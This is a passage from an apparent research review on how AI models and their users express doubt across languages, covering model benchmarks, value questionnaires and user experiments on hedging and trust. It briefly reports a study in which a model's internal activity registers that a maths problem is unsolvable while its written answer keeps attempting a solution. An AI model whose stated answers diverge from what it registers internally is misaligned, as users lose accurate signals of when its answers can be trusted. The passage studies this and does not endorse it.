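| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80.1% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Japanese | 88.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 60.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Japanese | 41.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 40.1% | 89.2% |

Llama accepted more true statements in Japanese and Korean than in English, but it also accepted about three quarters of the false ones, so its higher score on true statements is not good evidence that it knows more in those languages. Qwen3 tended to reject statements in both languages, including many true ones. This difference between the models is much easier to explain by their training than by a cultural reluctance among Japanese and Korean speakers to contradict people.

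Llama gave an answer other than "true" or "false" for fewer than one in 500 statements. This is weak evidence of how readily it admits ignorance, because it was told to give a definite judgement and Park and colleagues counted any other answer as an error.

### Questionnaires about values

Many studies look for culture in models by giving them questionnaires written for people. A common one is the Values Survey Module, based on the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions, on subjects such as work, national pride and obedience to rules, yield scores on six dimensions of culture. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave it to eight models and compared their scores with those of six countries. Five models came closest to the United States, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran. The two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were furthest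 from China.

The Iranian result should raise suspicion, since nothing known about how OpenAI and Meta train their models would lead one to expect it. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, explain a basic problem with such distances. The score for power distance, which concerns the acceptance of unequal power, is:

power distance = 35 × (*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25 × (*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + *C*

Here *m*₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and the researcher chooses the constant *C*. If a model's answers give 10 without the constant, it scores 40 with *C* = 30, the same as the United States, and 95 with *C* = 85, the same as Saudi Arabia. Nobody has published the constants used for the countries' scores, so the difference between a model's score and a country's has no fixed meaning.

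Asseri and Asseri avoided this by comparing a model only with itself, so the constant cancels out. In September 2026 they tested JEV, TypeSafe AI's decision model, in English and Arabic. They asked it to answer as various Saudi and American people, and then asked for its default answers, with no person described. In both languages, the default answers were closer to those it gave as Americans, though distinct from both groups. Asking in Arabic did not reliably move the default towards the Saudi answers, so a question's language is a poor proxy for the respondent's culture.

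JEV was also less confident in Arabic than in English, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tried eight versions of the request, and the difference was clear in only three. In one version that mixed the two languages, confidence was slightly higher for the Arabic questions than for the English ones. Confidence tended to depend more on the language of the instructions than on that of the questions. The lower confidence in Arabic could come from less training in the language, which TypeSafe acknowledges, or from how the researchers phrased the request.

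Even a clear difference could not show that JEV was better or worse calibrated in Arabic, because a question about values has no correct answer. If a model gives 60% to "agree", no one can check whether answers given 60% are right 60% of the time. The 60% is also not an estimate of how many people would agree.

One of the 24 questions does touch on norms of trustworthiness, asking whether someone can be a good manager without having precise answers to subordinates' questions. On a five-point scale, JEV agreed less when answering as a Saudi than as an American, by 0.29 points in English and 0.24 in Arabic. It has apparently learned to associate nationality with how badly admitting ignorance reflects on a manager. But these answers don't show how JEV itself behaves, since it may predict that Saudi employees want precise answers and still state its own doubts the same way to everyone.

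Questionnaires can give some indication of whether local training gives a model local attitudes. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India with six global ones, using international surveys and questions about everyday customs. The Indian models were no closer to Indian answers than the global models were. An average American respondent's answers were a better guide to Indian values than those of any Indian model, and regional training sometimes moved a model further from Indian answers. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially for pretraining. Many regional developers start from a global model, so its way of expressing doubt could also survive their training, but the study did not measure this.

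Models from the same country can also react differently to a change of language. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models act out a dispute over maritime territory in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Another model scored how threatening their statements were, from 0 to 1. In Turkish, the score of Meta's Llama 4 rose from 0.65 to 0.77, while that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.19. OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed. All three come from American companies, so knowing that a model is American isn't enough to predict the effect.

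But each model played only one country. Llama 4 played a stand-in for Greece in a dispute with a stand-in for Turkey, which may be why Turkish affected it as it did. Threats also differ from certainty, since a diplomat can make a threat tentatively or a concession firmly.

### Declining to answer, with and without permission

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) comes closer to testing whether assistants admit that they can't answer. The researchers gave six models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, including 1,102 that they had made unsolvable by removing or contradicting essential information. One prompt asked the model to solve the problem step by step. The other also allowed it to say that the problem was unsolvable.

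Without this permission, most models rarely abstained. The two Qwen3 models abstained most often, on about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and they recognized unsolvable problems better in Greek than in English. With permission, every model abstained much more often.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable, then checked whether the model's written answer agreed. For Google's Gemma 4, agreement on unsolvable problems rose from 27% to 76% in English when the prompt included permission to abstain, and from 29% to 79% in Greek. Permission therefore raised agreement by about 50 points, while the two languages differed by only two or three. In both languages, the model's internal activity often indicated that a problem was unsolvable, but without that permission the model kept trying to solve it.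 This could happen if its training had rewarded attempts more than abstentions.

Training for a particular language did change abstention. Two versions of Llama, one adapted to French and the other to Greek, abstained more in those languages than in English when the prompt allowed it, but they also rejected more solvable problems there. They abstained more readily without becoming much better at identifying when they should abstain. Adapting a model to any new language could accidentally have a similar effect, regardless of how its speakers view people who admit ignorance.

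No published study appears to measure how often the leading assistants of 2026 hedge or decline to answer unprompted in different languages, including Chinese and Japanese assistants in their home languages. Qwen3's results on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek are a poor substitute. A useful study would ask assistants from several countries ordinary questions, without giving examples or requesting a confidence level, and have the same bilingual raters judge all the answers.

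To compare when an assistant abstains in different languages, researchers could adapt a method from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). In that study, models answered multiple-choice questions and could choose an extra option "to avoid making an error". The researchers used these choices to calculate the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. If an assistant reached this point at 60% confidence in English and 75% in Japanese, on questions it found equally hard in both, it would be applying a stricter standard in Japanese, and a difference in skill could not easily explain the gap.

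## Experiments with people who use assistants

Trust, reliance and accuracy can change separately. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Accuracy here means whether the user ends up with the right answer. For example, a user may dislike a hedged answer but avoid a mistake because the hedge led them to check it.

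### Hedged answers to medical questions

The clearest early results on hedges come from *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the answers shown were wrong.

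The first of the three groups with AI saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a personal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For the third, half the answers began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, personal hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
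| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Gave the same answer as the system | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Personal hedges reduced people's wish to use the system and their agreement with it, but made people more accurate. These hedges had no clear effect on how competent and honest people thought the system was. Impersonal hedges did not differ reliably from no hedges on any of these measures.

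People who rated the system by how much they wanted to use it would therefore have marked down the version that helped them most. If raters judge answers the same way, they could penalize even hedges that help them.

The two kinds of hedge may differ in whose ignorance they express. When asked why the system was uncertain, 20.7% of people who saw personal hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This resembles the difference between "I don't know" and "nobody can answer that question" in Karlsson and Allwood's survey. For these American users, only the personal form seems to have made the speaker less credible. Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other cultures, and it is not known whether Swedish or Chinese users would react the same way.

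The gain in accuracy also depended on how bad the system was. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge told people nothing about whether that answer was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw personal hedges did better on wrong answers that had a hedge than on wrong answers without one (52.0% against 43.6%), and slightly worse on right answers that had a hedge (89.2% against 92.9%). If the system is right with probability *a*, adding a random hedge changes users' accuracy, in percentage points, by:

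8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.7 × *a*

This is positive only if the system is right less than about 70% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is just under 60%. These estimates are imprecise, and people might react differently to a more accurate system, but the estimates suggest that random hedges would do more harm than good in an assistant that is usually right.

Hedges also removed less than half of the harm from wrong answers. On questions that the AI got wrong, people were right 33.0% of the time if they saw no hedges and 47.8% if they saw personal hedges, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI.

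### Certainty in colour and in a closing sentence

An assistant can also show how sure it is without changing its wording. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw the same text with either low-certainty passages highlighted in orange, or both those passages in orange and high-certainty passages in green.

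Highlighting made people less trusting of the answers and less willing to share them. This happened both with orange alone and with orange and green together, but the effect was larger with orange alone. No group saw green alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking certainty by itself would lower trust. The effect was clear for inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not for gun control, immigration, police oversight or the effect of AI on jobs.

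Li and Aral measured trust by asking people whether an answer seemed accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy. They also recorded behaviour, but did not test whether people ended up with correct beliefs. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who saw a personal hedge were more likely to report searching the internet themselves. Lower trust may therefore lead some users to check an answer and others to lose interest in it.

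In a smaller experiment for *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed each of 68 English speakers six factual answers with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither.

| | Certain | No comment | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
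| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

The researchers had also put an error into half of the explanations, for example by placing Miami in California but correctly concluding that it is not on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. This 8-point difference is smaller than the 12-point difference between the certain and hesitant endings, so one sentence about confidence affected acceptance at least as much as a factual mistake in the argument. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether people's decisions were correct, so the higher acceptance rate could be good or bad for users.

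*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was modest, at 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

Accurate confidence information doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which people accepted an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing when to ignore it did not help them find the answer.

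In these experiments, signs of doubt tend to lower trust, at least when the doubt seems to be the assistant's own. The results for signs of certainty are less consistent. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a statement of certainty increased trust in the system compared with no comment, but raters in the preference data described earlier preferred plain texts to those with boosters. The setting may matter, since a rater who sees two answers side by side may find "I'm certain" superfluous, while a user who sees only one answer may find it reassuring. The participants were Americans or English speakers, so the experiments can't show whether their reactions reflect a cultural norm or a general liking for confidence.

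### Comparisons between countries

The largest cross-cultural experiments on trust in chatbots varied how human the chatbot seemed. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) report two of them in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, with 3,500 people from ten countries. Participants talked to GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food.

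In the first experiment, the researchers gave all 1,100 participants the same chatbot and asked them to rate how humanlike it seemed from 1 to 5. The average was 3.98 across six countries (Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil) and 3.29 across the other four (the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea). This grouping is a further reason not to expect a simple division between East and West.

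The second experiment gave 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States different versions of the chatbot. One change was to its design and included a human name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. The other made it warmer and more sociable. Neither was meant to change how sure the chatbot sounded, although the informal tone might have done so by accident. Participants did not find the humanlike versions more competent or intelligent, which is the judgement that stated confidence would be most likely to affect.

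The researchers measured trust partly with a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Across the six countries, people entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The humanlike changes increased the trust that Brazilian participants reported in questionnaires. Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the humanlike design without the extra warmth.

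These differences between countries are suggestive at best. About 100 people in each country used each version, and the researchers made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would appear significant by chance even if no version had any effect. The Brazilian results were positive for several outcomes, which makes chance less likely, but people who like a chatbot tend to rate it higher on everything. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory, yet they also conclude that effects on trust depend on culture, which their data support only weakly.

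*CompanionSim* (2026) reports more similar reactions. It tested companion-like chatbot behaviour in four countries and found effects like those in an earlier American sample, although baseline ratings varied considerably between demographic groups. Such baseline differences are likely to complicate studies of confidence too. For example, Japanese users might rate every answer lower than American users do without penalizing hedges more. To test whether they do, researchers would need to compare how much each group's ratings change when an answer includes a hedge.

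In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants to imagine an ideal future AI for a randomly assigned purpose, such as education or managing a home. The researchers did not test an assistant or ask participants how sure the AI should sound. On five-point scales, Chinese participants rated controlling AI 0.49 points less important than European Americans did, and feeling connected to it 1.20 points more important. African Americans generally fell between the two.

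In one question with some bearing on norms of trustworthiness, participants chose between an AI that "behaves consistently across different situations" and one whose behaviour varies with the situation. About 89% of the Chinese participants chose the second, compared with 40% of African Americans and 33% of European Americans. A rule that an assistant should state its doubts to everyone in the same way might therefore suit American expectations better than Chinese ones. But the question did not specify which behaviour would change. Someone could want an assistant to be formal at work and relaxed at home, but equally honest about its doubts in both places.

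The bilingual experiment by Rathi and colleagues varied stated confidence, but it compared languages rather than people from different cultures. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people may picture the model differently when they switch languages.

Repeating the medical experiment in two countries would directly test for a cultural difference. Among Americans, personal hedges reduced the wish to use the system by 0.34 points. If such hedges had no effect in the other country, researchers would need about 270 people in each of four groups (two countries, with and without hedges), or roughly 1,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting smaller differences would require many more people.

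### Saying "I don't know" with an assistant at hand

Assistants may also affect how willing users are to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

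In the first experiment, people without AI abstained on 36% of questions, while people who could consult it abstained on 6%. The model sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for abstaining.

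| How the AI's answer appeared | Paid for accuracy | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
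| Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with access to AI more accurate in all three experiments. It also made them ask the AI less often when they had the choice. In the two experiments with reminders, payment raised their abstention rate by about six percentage points, but they still abstained far less often than people without AI. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but found no clear evidence that it did.

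In the first experiment with reminders, paid participants with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly. Under the payment rule, which matches the one-point penalty described earlier, they lost about 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over all six. Paid participants without AI lost only about 3 cents in total. Both groups would have done better by always abstaining, as would the four language models that Kalai and colleagues tested under their highest penalties.

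Access to AI also made people much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Paid participants averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating the questions to the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to mislead the AI. The researchers found that GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone who had used such models had some reason to expect a good answer. Participants who repeated an answer they had just been given may also have misjudged the AI's reliability, rather than changed their attitude to admitting ignorance.

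The experiments also don't show that the AI's confident manner caused the effect. They compare having an AI that answers to having no AI, and never include an AI that hedges or says "I don't know". Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a personal hedge would have made people follow the advice somewhat less. The researchers counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers, so if some people moved from "I don't know" to "maybe green", their remaining doubt was not recorded.

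At least three of the five experiments recruited only people in the United States, so the results can't show whether users elsewhere are as quick to stop saying "I don't know". People in a country where admitting ignorance is judged more harshly might abstain less even without AI, leaving less abstention for AI to reduce. The experiments also didn't retest participants without AI, so they don't show whether the change lasts after people lose access to it.

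### Emails that sound like the draft

Writing tools might change how people express themselves as well as what they answer. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. Participants wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could generate and edit an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other.

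The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar markers per 100 words. When writing alone, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. The number of markers changed when participants had a draft.

| Change from the email written alone | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups moved furthest with the draft that differed most from their own style. This can be explained by how little they edited the drafts, without assuming that foreign conventions are especially influential. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the less a draft resembled participants' usual writing, the further their emails would move from it. Japanese participants did keep slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one (87% against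 90%), so they resisted the unfamiliar style a little.

The researchers designed the experiment to produce a large effect by choosing, from several candidates, the drafts that contrasted most in style. The mismatch may be smaller in ordinary use, because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. The analysis included only people who generated both drafts. Almost all the Japanese participants did, but only 64% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans said they wanted to write what they really felt.

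Sakai and colleagues measured politeness, not certainty, and an apology for a late request doesn't show whether the writer is sure of a fact. But hedges often express both politeness and uncertainty, so a draft that leaves out polite phrases such as "I'm afraid there may be a problem" could also make the writer sound surer. Researchers could test this by giving people drafts that state the same facts with and without hedges, then counting the hedges in the emails they send.

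### From users back to training

If users take on an assistant's manner, later models could learn it from the text that those users publish and the answers that they rate highly. A norm that came from a small group of raters might then spread to people who never shared it, and later training could treat their new habits as an independent preference. Researchers have observed some parts of this loop, but others are conjecture.

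| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users keep an assistant's style in text they send | Observed for politeness in emails by Sakai and colleagues, not for certainty |
| Users abstain less while they have access to AI | Observed by Marcoccia and colleagues |
| Users keep these habits when they write or answer alone | Conjecture |
| People who receive such text change their own expectations | Conjecture, proposed by Sakai and colleagues |
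| Users' changed writing alters how later models express doubt | Conjecture, though models do copy such conventions from text |
| Users come to prefer the assistant's manner and reward it in ratings | Conjecture, though ratings do influence models |

Many people in different countries already see AI answers without asking for them. When Li and Aral ran a large sample of real search queries through Google, AI answers appeared for 42% of the queries in the United States and 33% in Brazil. This shows that people are exposed to the same product, but not that they imitate it. Private emails like those in the experiment would not normally appear in a collection of web pages, so the part of the loop that runs through training text would depend more on public writing such as forum posts and articles.

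Whether the loop can reinforce itself depends largely on what people do when they write alone. Suppose people hedge in a share *h* of the statements they write alone, an assistant hedges in a share *a*, and people use the assistant for a share *w* of what they publish. If they keep its wording, the share of hedged statements in new text is:

(1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *a*

With *h* = 50%, *a* = 10% and *w* = 30%, the result is 38%. Even if later assistants never hedged, the share would fall only to 35%, because people would still hedge in the 70% that they wrote alone. It would fall below 35% only if people's own habits changed or they used assistants for more of their writing. Researchers have not yet observed a change in people's own habits of expressing certainty.

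Ratings could have a stronger effect, because preference training can exaggerate small differences. In the earlier idealized calculation, with β at 0.5, a model that starts by hedging in half of its answers would hedge in 31% of them if 60% of raters chose the plain version. If familiarity with plain answers raised that share of raters to 65%, the model would hedge in about 22%. The effect could also run the other way, since users accustomed to an assistant's informative hedges might come to expect them.

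An experiment could test both routes at once. Researchers would give people in two countries an assistant that either hedges or answers plainly, and let them use it for several weeks. Afterwards, participants would write without AI and choose between hedged and plain versions of the same answers. If both their writing and their choices had moved towards the style of the assistant they used, that would give some support to the two least certain links between users and later training. If only the emails they wrote with its help had changed, the assistant would have altered their text but not their norms.
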